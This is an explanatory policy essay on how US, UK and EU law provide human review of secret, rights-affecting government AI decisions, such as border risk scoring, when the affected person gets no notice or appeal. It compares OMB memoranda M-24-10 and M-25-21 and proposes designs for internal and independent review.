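# Human oversight of rights-impacting AI when notice or appeal is barred

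## Secret AI decisions and the duty to oversee them another way

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which travellers to search, which tax returns to audit, which benefit claims to refuse and whom to investigate. When a decision goes against someone, an official usually tells them, and they can ask a human to review it. Secrecy rules sometimes remove one or both of these protections, because a warning would tip off a suspect or an explanation would teach people how to evade the system. Lawyers and officials then need another human check to protect people whom the system picks out by mistake, and their proposals fall into four groups. Some would leave the check to staff inside the agency, some would give the secret file to an independent body, and some would test the system's decisions in bulk. Others argue that an agency can always tell everyone affected at least something.

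The US federal government wrote a duty to provide such a check into policy in March 2024 and dropped it about a year later. The policy came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies run themselves. OMB's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, introduced the category of rights-impacting AI. AI falls into this category if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation, and the decision significantly affects their civil rights or privacy, their opportunities in areas such as housing and work, or their access to important services. OMB also listed uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting, including assessing the risk posed by people travelling to the United States, choosing whom to audit, and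 detecting benefit fraud. Agencies tend to guard their methods in all these areas.

Notice means telling a person that an agency used AI in a decision about them. An appeal is the person's request that a human with the power to change the decision reconsider it. Substitute oversight is any human check meant to replace an appeal that the person cannot bring.

In an invented example, an American engineer works abroad and flies home about once a month. Before each landing, a risk model at the border agency scores the passengers using their booking data and past cases, and her score is always high. Officers take her aside, search her bags, question her for an hour or two and let her go. They have found nothing in eleven trips. Nobody at the agency knows that the cause is her phone number, which the phone company reissued to her. It used to belong to a man under investigation for smuggling, and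 it still links her bookings to his. She is a false positive, meaning that the system flags her wrongly. She guesses that some list is to blame and writes to the agency, which replies that it can neither confirm nor deny holding anything about her.

US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), operates a real system of this general kind, the Automated Targeting System. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974* (2010) gives a good public account of it. This rule exempted the system from parts of the Privacy Act, the law that lets people see and correct federal records about themselves. The system was then milder in some respects than the invented one. It gave risk scores to cargo but not to travellers. It picked people out using rules that staff had drawn from intelligence and past cases, or because a name or birth date matched an enforcement record, and an officer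 made the decision. Travellers could obtain the raw booking data that airlines had sent in about them, and could ask a court to review most enforcement actions. A later DHS notice describes the system as performing risk assessments on information about international travellers.

In the 2010 rule, DHS responded to two members of the public who had objected that the databases feeding the system contained errors. It said that, apart from booking data, the system only analysed what other databases held, so a person seeking redress should seek it through those databases. That is sensible advice for someone who knows which database is wrong, but the engineer would first have to find out that a smuggling file exists and that her phone number is in it.

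### What an appeal does

An appeal does several jobs at once, and secrecy does not make all of them equally hard to replace.

The most obvious purpose of notice and appeal is to bring in facts that the agency lacks. The engineer could resolve the problem by saying when she got her phone number. A reviewer with every file open sees the same number in two places and has little reason to doubt the link. He might think of asking the phone company, but nothing prompts him to. In its regulations on exempt records, DHS (2024) defends secrecy on the opposite grounds, reasoning that investigators can often get vital information about a person only from others who know them, and that asking the person would reveal the investigation. Both can be true of different people. But someone in the engineer's position holds the missing fact herself, and a substitute for notice and appeal will find it only by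 luck, by checking outside records, or by reading whatever she volunteers without knowing what she is answering.

An appeal also corrects the individual case. A substitute can do that too if the reviewer has the power to clear a name, but people hurt by a mistake identify themselves by appealing. Without appeals, a reviewer has to find the engineer among everyone the model flagged, and most of the others may have been flagged reasonably. A mechanical trigger, such as ten fruitless searches in a row, would find her, but a random sample probably would not.

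A substitute for appeals is more useful for finding patterns of error, where it may even outperform appeals. If thirty travellers win appeals because they inherited a stranger's phone number, the agency learns that its model mishandles recycled numbers. But appeals are a poor sample, because they come from people who know that something happened, can write a decent letter and have the time. An analyst who draws cases at random from the agency's own records avoids that bias and doesn't need to contact the people concerned.

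An appeal also requires an official to write down why the agency acted as it did, and the official sometimes discovers that there was no good reason. Anyone with authority to demand a written justification can produce this effect, even if the traveller never reads the result. But officials may write less carefully for a colleague than for an opponent.

No substitute can fully replace a hearing. Many people think that a person has a claim to speak before the state searches, refuses or investigates them, even when speaking will change nothing. A secret review may be thorough and reach the right answer, but the engineer does not know that it took place. Even the closest substitute, a lawyer who argues for her in her absence, does not let her speak for herself.

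### The duty in M-24-10

OMB's M-24-10 covered notice and appeals in neighbouring paragraphs of section 5(c)(v), which listed extra practices for rights-impacting AI. Agencies had to adopt these practices by December 1, 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

Paragraph D required agencies to tell people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits, so far as other law and government-wide guidance allowed. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where a right of appeal existed, information about it. Paragraph E required agencies, where practicable, to give timely human consideration, and a remedy if one was due, to anyone who wanted to contest the AI's effect on them. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the phrasing to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights,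 a 2022 White House white paper, and its side-by-side comparison shows that whole phrases match. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10.

The last sentence of Paragraph E required an agency to create "appropriate alternative mechanisms for human oversight of the AI" whenever law, government-wide guidance or impracticability prevented it from offering an appeal. OMB did not define "appropriate", give an example, or say who should oversee the AI.

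The last sentence of paragraph E most naturally means that agencies had to add something in place of the missing appeal, though it does not require anyone to open the engineer's file. Because the sentence calls for oversight "of the AI" rather than a second look at a decision, an agency could read it narrowly and say that a yearly review of the whole system is enough. That reading covers two functions of an appeal, finding patterns and giving reasons, but leaves out the person's own case. It would also make the sentence redundant, because other paragraphs already required agencies to monitor every rights-impacting system, have humans review it at least once a year, and involve an internal authority with no direct part in developing or operating it.

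Another paragraph of the memorandum, on consulting the people a system affects, hints at what OMB may have had in mind. OMB accepted there that an agency investigating benefit fraud cannot consult the target of its investigation, and suggested that it might instead consult a representative group, civil society organisations or academics. The memorandum therefore already contained the idea of a stand-in for an absent person, though OMB did not explicitly apply it to appeals.

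The duty to create an alternative also applies only to appeals. Paragraph D has no matching sentence for cases where secrecy blocks notice. In its footnote 49, OMB acknowledged that immediate notice might be inappropriate during an active law enforcement investigation and that disclosure might come later, for instance before a defendant's trial. Delayed notice is fair to someone whom prosecutors eventually charge, but it serves innocent people worst. Nobody will ever charge the engineer, because she has done nothing, so there is no later stage at which she must be notified.

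The memorandum's other provision for secret uses applied to whole systems. Agencies had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. They might have to report uses omitted for secrecy to OMB, and each year they had to release aggregate figures on them, including how many affected rights or safety and how far they complied with the required practices. OMB and the public could learn from these figures that secret systems existed and roughly how many, but the figures did not lead to human review of a particular traveller's score.

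OMB's published reply to comments on the draft, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), partly explains why it did not ask for more on notice. In the 208 submissions, some commenters wanted stricter and more detailed notice, while others thought the draft was already too burdensome. OMB replied that government decisions vary too much for one uniform notice rule, and that other laws on notice, including the constitutional guarantee of due process, continued to apply in full. The second point is correct, but it helps least where those other laws have their own secrecy exceptions.

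M-24-10 did not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a category that federal statute defines, and it exempted the intelligence agencies from the required practices. The duty therefore did not apply to the most secret uses. Commenters had warned that agencies might use the national security label to exempt immigration and policing tools. OMB answered that the executive order behind the memorandum required the exclusion, and that the law restricts which systems can be labeled this way. The engineer could not have gone to court to enforce the duty either, because OMB stated that the memorandum governed agencies' own conduct and "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt the required practices, and OMB withdrew the memorandum four months later, which left them little time to work out what an appropriate alternative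 might look like.

### What changed in April 2025

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, came on April 3, 2025. It merged rights-impacting AI and a related safety category into one broader class, high-impact AI. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), a fact sheet on the change, describes the single category as a way to track uses that need heightened diligence because they may affect Americans' rights or safety. Under the basic test, which barely changed, an output must still be a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect.

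The list of presumed uses changed in ways that matter for secret decisions. It no longer includes choosing whom to audit. The travel entry now covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek access to the United States, whereas the earlier version covered individuals in general. The engineer is an American, so the new travel entry would not cover her. Her case could still qualify under a separate entry for risk assessments in law enforcement, or under the general definition, but the agency would have more room to argue that it doesn't.

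OMB's M-25-21 drops the duty to tell people about adverse decisions. It mentions notice to individuals only for pilot programmes, whose participants should, when possible, learn enough to decide whether to take part. People affected by AI-enabled decisions are to have timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". M-25-21 also omits the old text's sentence on alternative mechanisms, which required an agency that could not offer an appeal to provide something in its place. An agency can now conclude that an appeal is not appropriate in a secret case without having to provide an alternative.

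| Question | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agency tell a person about an adverse AI-based decision? | Yes, so far as other law and guidance allow | No such duty |
| What if immediate notice would harm an investigation? | Notice may come later | Not addressed |
| Must the agency offer an appeal to a human? | Where practicable and lawful | "When appropriate" |
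| What if it cannot offer one? | It must create alternative human oversight | Not addressed |

M-25-21 still requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", whether or not anyone can appeal. An official who wanted to protect the engineer could reasonably argue that oversight is suitable only if it is stronger where the affected person cannot appeal. But making that argument would be the official's choice, because the text no longer ties any extra duty to the lack of an appeal.

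Friedler and Selbst compare the two memoranda at length and are struck most by how much stayed the same. Both define AI identically, require testing, impact assessments, monitoring and some process for remedies, and direct agencies to stop using a system that does not comply. But Friedler and Selbst also find a shift away from individual redress. The new memorandum dropped both notice and the right to opt out of an AI decision in favour of a human one. In their view, the targeted removal of these two protections points to a regime that manages risk across a whole system and gives the individual little to invoke. They also caution against reading a motive into every cut. The memorandum shrank from about 14,700 words to about 9,700, apparently in part for brevity, and for several deletions they cannot tell whether OMB was trimming or changing policy.

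The sentence on alternatives could have been lost in either way, and the difference hardly matters to the person concerned. The continuity that Friedler and Selbst describe holds for people who can use an ordinary appeal, because that appeal remains. There is much less continuity for people who cannot, since the old memorandum protected them mainly through the sentence that is now missing.

As far as the public record shows, M-25-21 remains in force. OMB's online list of memoranda has no successor to it as of June 24, 2026. OMB's December memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets contract terms for buying large language models. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel agency was still sorting hiring tools by whether they require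 closer risk management. Some agencies have since written their own rules. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the department's new policy allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in it. National security agencies still follow separate rules, and *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the directive that President Trump issued for them in June.

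### Where the secrecy comes from

Both memoranda deferred to other laws on secrecy and created none themselves. Those laws protect quite different things. When commenters asked OMB to make agencies publish their AI documentation, OMB declined, citing existing rules that restrict the release of sensitive law enforcement information, classified information, personal data and internal deliberations.

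Active investigations are the most familiar reason. The Privacy Act would ordinarily let the engineer see her records, ask for corrections and learn who else had received them. DHS has claimed exemptions from all three for many record systems, because granting any of these rights could alert the subject of an investigation, who might then destroy evidence, pressure witnesses or flee. The department has committed to justifying the exemptions case by case, when someone makes a request.

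Two features of these exemptions go beyond secrecy. One reason DHS gives against correcting records is the burden of repeatedly reopening investigations, a workload concern that would apply even if the person knew everything. The department has also exempted many of these records from the Act's requirement that files be accurate, relevant, timely and complete, because investigators cannot know in advance which information will meet that standard. This is reasonable as a rule for gathering leads, but it puts the engineer in an awkward position, because she cannot correct her file and the agency has no duty under the Act to make sure it is right.

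Agencies also keep a second thing secret, which is how they select people. An agency may not mind a person knowing the outcome but still want to hide how it chose. The standard example is Section 6103 of the US tax code, which provides that no law shall require disclosure of the standards for selecting tax returns for examination, or of the data behind those standards, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. A taxpayer who knew the threshold at which a deduction draws attention could stay just under it. Unlike the secrecy of an investigation, this secrecy has no natural end, because the agency will want to use the same method next year.

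Classified information is different again, since the bar depends on harm to national security and applies to whole categories of readers. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may share classified material only with people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work. The order also lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is classified. That provision is one legal basis for the letter the engineer received. A reviewer with the right clearance can read the file, so classification excludes the engineer far more completely than it excludes an overseer.

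Trade secrets can weaken an appeal even when they don't bar notice. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, and many agencies buy their models from companies. The Act does not stop an agency from telling a person that it used AI, or from hearing an appeal on the facts. But the official who hears the appeal may be unable to explain the score, and may not know the explanation either. In M-24-10, OMB anticipated that some agencies would have no access to the code, model or data of the systems they bought, and told them to test such systems by submitting queries and observing the outputs. Vendors complained that the draft's documentation requirements could expose their trade secrets. OMB pointed to wording that asked for "sufficient descriptive information" about the data, and kept the requirement.

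Choosing a substitute first requires establishing what a given law hides and from whom. Whether all this secrecy is necessary is a separate and much-disputed question.

### Notice, appeal or both

Secrecy can block notice while leaving an appeal formally open. DHS runs a redress process for travellers' complaints, and its regulations let people see what they submitted but not material from investigative files. The engineer can use such a process even if nobody will tell her what it found, and if she happens to mention her new phone number, a careful official may work out what happened. She knows to complain because officers keep searching her bags, but a person whose social media posts are secretly monitored by an agency has no such clue.

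The wording of M-24-10 was also weakest here. An agency with a complaints form could claim that it offered an appeal and so had no duty to create an alternative, even for people who didn't know they had anything to complain about. One could reply that an opportunity to appeal doesn't count if nobody knows about it. The memorandum did not settle the point and left each agency to decide whether its own process was enough.

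The reverse combination occurs when a model selects a taxpayer's return for audit. She learns of the audit from a letter, which need not mention the model. She can dispute any extra tax the examiner proposes, but she has no ordinary way to contest the selection itself, which brings months of paperwork, and section 6103 keeps the criteria from her. Because she is already talking to the agency, a substitute process could at least include asking her questions without revealing anything. By its plain terms, the 2024 duty would have applied if the audit counted as a significant effect.

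The hardest case is when both notice and appeal are missing. Suppose the agency closes the engineer's complaint unread because any substantive handling of it might reveal the smuggling file. She never gets notice and has nobody to appeal to, and the model keeps scoring her before every flight. Any checking will happen without her, and the agency's own staff are best placed to begin it.

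## The case for review inside the agency

Internal review means substitute oversight by staff of the agency that uses the AI. Its supporters first point out that a cleared official at the border agency can already lawfully read the smuggling file, the engineer's bookings and the rules behind her score, so checking can start immediately. An outsider may first need a security clearance, a change in the law or a vendor's consent. Each extra reader also adds some risk of a leak, which matters a good deal if the file names an informant.

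Reviewers inside the agency also know the work. Someone who has spent years at a targeting desk knows that a phone match is weaker evidence than a passport match, and that some airlines fill in booking fields carelessly. A judge with the same file would have to learn this from the agency.

Timing may matter even more. The model scores passengers before they land, so a reviewer inside the agency could remove the engineer's flag during her flight. A tribunal might not rule until months later, after officers had searched her several more times.

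Supporters of internal review can also appeal to responsibility. An agency that leaves outsiders to find its errors may take less care to avoid them. Current US national security policy tends to support this view. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, the June 2026 directive on AI, President Trump wrote that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties.

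The case for internal review rests on the claims that only agency officials can review enough cases in time and that a good procedure can make them do it properly. It does not depend on officials being unusually fair-minded.

### A review that starts without a complaint

An agency can use its existing records to start an internal review without a complaint. Its system could open a review when officers have searched a traveller five times and found nothing, when one piece of data accounts for most of a score, or when two files with different names and birth dates share a phone number. The agency should also review a small random sample of cases to catch errors that no one anticipated. A reviewer should check every decision that is hard to undo, such as a refusal to let someone board, before it takes effect.

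Setting the trigger for review at five searches balances reviewers' workload against harm to travellers. Suppose that one in ten frequently flagged travellers is a smuggler, and that a search catches a smuggler one time in four because he carries nothing on most trips. After five fruitless searches, the chance that a traveller is a smuggler falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 40. After eleven, the engineer's total, it is about 1 in 200. These figures are invented, and a smuggler who notices that officers always search him may stop carrying anything, which would make clean searches weaker evidence of innocence. Waiting for eleven searches would give reviewers fewer and clearer cases, but it would put each innocent traveller through six more searches.

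The reviewer should be someone who did not build or buy the model, does not run it, and took no part in flagging this traveller. It also helps if nobody judges the reviewer's manager by the number of seizures. But a reviewer too far from the work, such as someone from the personnel department, would lack the knowledge that justifies internal review. An experienced officer from a different targeting unit, on loan to the agency's civil liberties office for a year or two, might be a good compromise.

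This reviewer needs the underlying records as well as the targeting desk's summary. The summary would probably repeat the mistaken claim that the traveller's phone number links her to a known smuggler. The records might show that the smuggler last used the number four years ago, and that it first appeared in her bookings two years after that. The reviewer should also see the result of every earlier search. There is a case for hiding the score until he has formed his own view of the evidence, because of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's suggestion when they should question it.

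An internal advocate then has to argue for the traveller. This would be an agency employee with the same access as the reviewer, whose job is to find the best innocent explanation and work out what would confirm it. The advocate should suspect from the two-year gap that the number was reissued, and would ask for the phone company's subscriber records. The advocate also needs the right to send a written disagreement to someone more senior, because otherwise the reviewer can ignore it.

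The question the agency gives the reviewer can decide the outcome. If he asks whether the original flag was reasonable, the engineer loses, because almost anyone who saw the same number in both files would have made the link. The reviewer should ask whether he would flag her today, knowing everything now on file, and the agency should have to justify a yes. The justification can be weaker for a bag search than for a refusal of entry, because the harm is smaller.

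A reviewer who disagrees with the flag must be able to remove it or pass the case to a named official, who has to act within a few days and give written reasons for refusing. The agency also needs a default while it waits for the phone company, such as giving the engineer an ordinary inspection unless the file contains something worse than a phone match.

Removing the flag won't help for long if the model scores her next booking from the same data. Somebody has to correct the smuggling file so that it shows when the man stopped using the number, and send the correction to every system that copied the link. Then they should run the model again on her bookings to check that her score has fallen. Where DHS has exempted a file from the Privacy Act's accuracy requirement, the agency's own procedure would have to require these steps. The same error has probably affected other people, and a search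 for old phone numbers in smuggling files would find some of them.

Finally, the reviewer logs what started the review, which records he opened, how long he spent, what the advocate argued and the reasons for his decision. Summary figures go to the agency head and, as far as secrecy allows, to Congress. The most useful figures are probably the share of reviews that changed the result and the number of times a reviewer overruled the advocate. A very low rate of changes could mean that the model is accurate or that reviewers approve everything, and an inspector can use the detailed logs to examine the cases and find out which.

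If all of this works, officers stop searching the engineer after her fifth trip. She never finds out why.

### The British duty to reconsider

The closest legal rule to this design is in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the law on automated decisions by the police and other law enforcement bodies. The new rules, sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, came fully into force on February 5, 2026. They apply when a decision has an adverse legal effect on a person, or a similarly significant one, and no human was meaningfully involved in making it. A police force must then give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

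Section 50C(3) lifts these duties where secrecy is needed to avoid obstructing an official inquiry, avoid prejudicing the detection or prosecution of crime, protect public security or national security, or protect the rights of others. But the police force must then reconsider the fully automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, whether or not the person affected knows about it.

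Under the *Data Protection Act 2018* as first passed, the force had to notify the person in writing, and the person then had a month to ask for reconsideration. The human check therefore depended on the person knowing about the decision, whereas under the 2025 amendment the decision itself triggers the check.

Police forces also have a reason to comply, because the law makes reconsideration a condition of the exemption. A force that skips it loses the exemption and owes the person the full set of safeguards, including information about the decision. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, describes reconsideration as a post-decision safeguard that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lacks. It adds that Parliament revised the rules for the intelligence services in a similar way.

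Section 50C leaves out most of the steps of a full internal review. The reconsideration starts without a complaint, which is its great merit, but the official who reconsiders may work in the unit that runs the model. Nobody has to argue for the person, correct the underlying record or log the result, and section 50C sets no standard for the new decision. Ministers can fill one gap by making regulations under section 50D, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, about what counts as meaningful human involvement. Their separate power to add safeguards applies only to the ordinary safeguards, which the exemption removes.

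The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set a fairly demanding standard for human intervention in its guidance on the earlier provisions, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*. The ICO tells forces to analyse the decision carefully and consider all the available input and output data, because a token review does not count. A reviewer who followed that advice would at least open both files and see the phone number.

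Reconsideration also comes after the decision, so it does not offer the early intervention that supporters of internal review value. The engineer flies every month, so reconsidering her case after one search could spare her the next, but it would not help a traveller who had already missed a funeral.

The rule is limited further because it applies only when no human had a meaningful part in the decision. The ICO noted that fully automated decisions with adverse outcomes are rare in law enforcement. Suppose a British customs agency ran the engineer's model to detect smuggling. If an officer weighed the evidence before deciding to search her, section 50C would not apply, and she would get neither the ordinary safeguards nor the reconsideration. That is defensible when the officer really does weigh the evidence, because a human has then checked her case before the search.

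This arrangement works badly when the officer's involvement is small but just enough to count as meaningful. Section 50A is meant to prevent this by requiring whoever assesses the involvement to consider how far the decision rested on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. An agency whose officers search everyone with a high score would struggle to argue that a human had decided. But the agency itself makes the first assessment, in private, and has less work to do if it finds that the involvement was meaningful.

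### What the US memoranda offer

OMB's two memoranda mainly cover whole AI systems, but both contain provisions that an agency could adapt to individual cases. The 2025 memorandum's provisions are generally looser.

| Provision | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | Before use, an office with no direct part in development reviews the impact assessment and test results | A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development comments on the impact assessment |
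| Periodic human review | At least yearly and after significant changes, with new testing and an authority outside development and operation | Periodic, where feasible |
| Fail-safe | Required when immediate human intervention is impracticable | Required when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Outside views | Consult affected communities; a representative group may stand in for the target of an investigation | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |

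An independent reviewer might have looked at the engineer's model before launch and asked how it handles reissued phone numbers. That would have protected her better than any later review of her file, and protected everyone else with the same problem. But the reviewer would have to think of the question while reading an impact assessment. Under M-25-21, the agency must pass the reviewer's comments to the official who signs to accept the risk. The official cannot later claim not to have known about them, but can still sign. The 2025 text also bars only developers from doing the review, so the reviewer could come from the unit that uses the scores every day.

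A fail-safe limits the damage from errors that nobody finds. OMB gave the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for human approval. Border screening is slower, but a fail-safe could work there too. An agency could allow officers only a brief inspection on the basis of a high score alone, and require them to record some other ground before questioning anyone for an hour. The system would still flag the engineer wrongly, but each mistake would delay her by ten minutes.

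The representative group, which OMB wanted only for consultation, could do more for secret cases. A travellers' association may well know that phone companies reissue numbers, that relatives share addresses, and that some names have several spellings, even though it cannot know that the engineer's number once belonged to a smuggler. The agency could collect such explanations without revealing any target, and an internal advocate could check every case against the list. OMB left the representative group out of M-25-21, but agencies can still consult one.

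### The national security framework and its replacement

Neither OMB memorandum covers national security systems. The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) did. The framework presumed an AI use to be high-impact if it significantly influenced whether officials classified someone as a known or suspected terrorist, or whether they let someone into the country. It also prohibited agencies from using AI to make the final decision on entry. The framework would have given the engineer some protection if her score had come from a national security system.

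Agencies had to have each high-impact system evaluated, as far as practicable, by an authority not directly involved in developing it. They also had to train staff not to rely too heavily on AI, give them a way to report improper uses, and set up procedures for referring doubtful decisions to senior leaders. Each agency head had to appoint oversight officials who reported directly to the head or the principal deputy. Their suggested tasks included making sure the agency could investigate and redress complaints about its AI, even anonymous ones. An oversight official had to report on this work at least once a year, publicly as far as classification allowed.

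The framework gave individual notice and appeal only to federal personnel, including service members and people with a job offer. An agency that used AI in refusing an employee access to classified information had to tell the employee and, where practicable, offer human reconsideration, as far as the law allowed. The framework required neither for a traveller whom the same agency classified as a suspected terrorist. It also had nothing like M-24-10's sentence on alternative oversight, so the traveller depended entirely on the agency's internal controls.

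An essay in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, described those controls as having some promise. It suggested that the agencies' AI Governance Boards might come to require officials to justify their decisions to one another. The boards had to include legal and civil liberties officials as well as people who worked on the agency's core mission, so a targeting unit might have had to defend its model to colleagues with other priorities. The essay also urged Congress to find out how the executive branch was carrying out the policy.

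In NSPM-11, the White House rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The directive does not name the framework, but the Biden White House had issued the framework under that memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. In a fact sheet explaining the decision, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors.

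The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects that the new directive contains no comparable framework for protecting rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises the directive for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when noncitizens in the United States have constitutional protections too. The engineer is a citizen, but the wording might matter for a permanent resident with the same phone number.

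The directive ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September. There is no public sign of one as of early December 2026. The White House wants the policy to match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so it may well bring back an internal reviewer. It is less likely to require agencies to replace a missing appeal, because M-25-21 does not require that. Rules that agencies adopted while the framework was in force may survive for now, since the directive requires agency heads to update them after the new guidance comes out.

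### Civil liberties officers and inspectors general

Some internal overseers are required by statute, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000ee–1* requires ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security and the FBI, to designate at least one senior officer for privacy and civil liberties, who reports directly to the agency head. The head must ensure access to any material and staff that the officer "determines to be necessary", so a targeting desk should not be able to withhold the engineer's file. Federal employees may not punish anyone for bringing the officer an honest complaint about a counterterrorism programme. The officer must also report to Congress on reviews, complaints and their outcomes. Congress first required these reports every quarter, reduced this to twice a year in 2014, and has required only one a year since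 2022.

These officers have the access that an internal reviewer needs, but the statute makes them advisers without the power to decide. An officer can investigate the searches and tell the agency head that they were a mistake, but cannot lift the flag. The statute requires periodic reviews of the agency's actions and policies, and adequate procedures for complaints, but it does not require anyone to look for people in the engineer's position. It does not appear to prevent an agency head from going further and issuing an internal order that makes the officer's staff the reviewers for every case that trips a trigger.

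Inspectors general, who run audit and investigation offices inside federal agencies, are further from the chain of command. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, they report to Congress as well as to the agency head. A neighbouring section of Title 42 also requires them to review their agency's privacy procedures periodically, and lets them hire an independent organisation to do it. The 1978 Act bars agencies from transferring operational duties to them, so an inspector general could not run the engineer's review, but could take fifty closed reviews from the log and check whether anyone had opened the source records.

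### When the agency judges itself

An agency that reviews its own decisions has reasons to find that it was right. If a reviewer clears a smuggler, the log shows who did it, but if he leaves an innocent traveller flagged, probably nobody will ever trace the harm to him. Secrecy makes this imbalance worse, because the traveller can't go to court over a decision she doesn't know about. Even an honest reviewer may share the assumption that caused the error. If everyone at the agency treats a phone match as solid evidence, a colleague from another unit probably will too.

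The usual reply is to separate the reporting lines. A reviewer who answers to the civil liberties officer can annoy the head of targeting without risking a promotion. This protects the reviewer against pressure from the unit under review, but less against pressure from the top, since the civil liberties officer and the head of targeting ultimately have the same boss, who can also cut the officer's staff. The yearly report to Congress gives the officer an audience outside the agency, but a report made up mostly of totals would not reveal that one phone number had caused eleven searches. A separate reporting line also does nothing about shared assumptions, so the agency also needs someone with a duty to disagree.

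The internal advocate is supposed to do that and also make up for the person's absence. The engineer's case makes this arrangement look better than it is, because the phone company holds the missing fact. Suppose instead that a benefits agency's model flags a man because a large sum passed through his bank account. The money belonged to his sister, who was hiding it from a violent husband. He could explain this in a minute, but no record or representative group would lead the agency to the explanation. An advocate could point out that money in an account does not always belong to the account holder, and ask the reviewer to give the deposit less weight. That might be enough if the case against him were weak, but the advocate would be arguing from a general possibility.

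Internal review is therefore likely to work best for errors that leave traces in records, such as mistaken identity and stale data. It will do worse when the innocent explanation isn't in any record. Agencies can sometimes get the missing information by asking ordinary questions. A border officer could ask every tenth passenger how long they have had their phone number, and include the engineer without revealing anything. In the benefits case, almost any question about the deposit would reveal the investigation.

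The advocate is not fully independent either, because the agency pays them and they face a milder version of the reviewer's incentives. A fixed term would help, as would a supervisor who judges the arguments by their quality and ignores how often they succeed, though the advocate will still never meet the person whose case they argue.

Supporters of internal review can concede much of this and still keep most cases inside the agency by proposing automatic referral to an outsider under fixed conditions. A case might be referred when the reviewer overrules the advocate, when a flag has lasted more than a year, when a traveller is flagged again after the agency has cleared her, or when the agency upholds a decision as serious as a refusal of entry. The referral has to be automatic because reviewers who could choose would tend to send the cases they felt sure about. If the agency reviewed 600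 cases a year and one in twenty met these conditions, the outsider would read thirty files, few enough to answer most worries about cost and leaks.

Referral gives the decision to someone whose career does not depend on the agency, though it does not by itself supply the missing facts. If the agency fixed the engineer's score but forgot to correct the smuggling file, her next few bookings would set off the trigger again and send her case to the outside reviewer. That reviewer could help her only if they were allowed to read the whole file and had the legal power to make the agency change it.

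## The case for an independent body that sees the secret file

An appeal normally brings in someone with no stake in whether the agency was right. Internal review loses this independence, which supporters of an independent review body consider the part of an appeal most worth keeping. Such a body is a regulator, tribunal or board outside the agency, with legal power to see its secret material. Its supporters think that whoever acts in the individual's place must not answer to the agency, must see the whole file, and must be able to order a remedy.

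Dropping any one of these conditions undermines the rest. An independent judge who reads only the targeting desk's summary will probably agree that officers should search the engineer. A reviewer who has full access and powers but needs the agency head's approval for a promotion is no more independent than an internal reviewer.

The power to order a remedy matters more in secret cases than in ordinary ones. An ombudsman can often rely on recommendations, because if the government ignores one, the complainant can go to a newspaper, a member of parliament or a court. The engineer could not do this, because nobody would tell her about the recommendation.

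Secrecy also makes it matter more who answers. If the border agency writes that it has checked the engineer's file and found everything in order, she learns very little, because it could send the same letter without checking. The same letter from a judge who read the file and could have overruled the agency gives her some reason to believe it.

Supporters of internal review worry that an independent body could cause leaks and delay. Judges in many countries read secret material when they approve wiretaps, so governments have long trusted some outsiders with it. The concern about delay is harder to answer, so an independent body works best as a second stage, after the agency's own staff have had a chance to fix any mistake.

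### Indirect access through a regulator

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers personal data that police and other authorities use to deal with crime. People can normally ask whether the police hold data about them, see that data, and have mistakes corrected. Each country may restrict these rights for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, much the same reasons as in Britain's section 50C(3). If a country does so, Article 17 requires it to let people exercise the rights through the data protection regulator. Under this indirect access, the regulator checks the secret file on the person's behalf.

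Suppose a European police force ran the engineer's model. She would write to the regulator. At the regulator's request, the force would have to hand over all the personal data it was processing about her, anything else the regulator needed, and its written reasons for refusing her access. The regulator would then check whether the force was using the data lawfully, and could order it to correct or erase the link to the smuggler. The regulator would tell her at least that it had carried out the necessary checks and that she could go to court.

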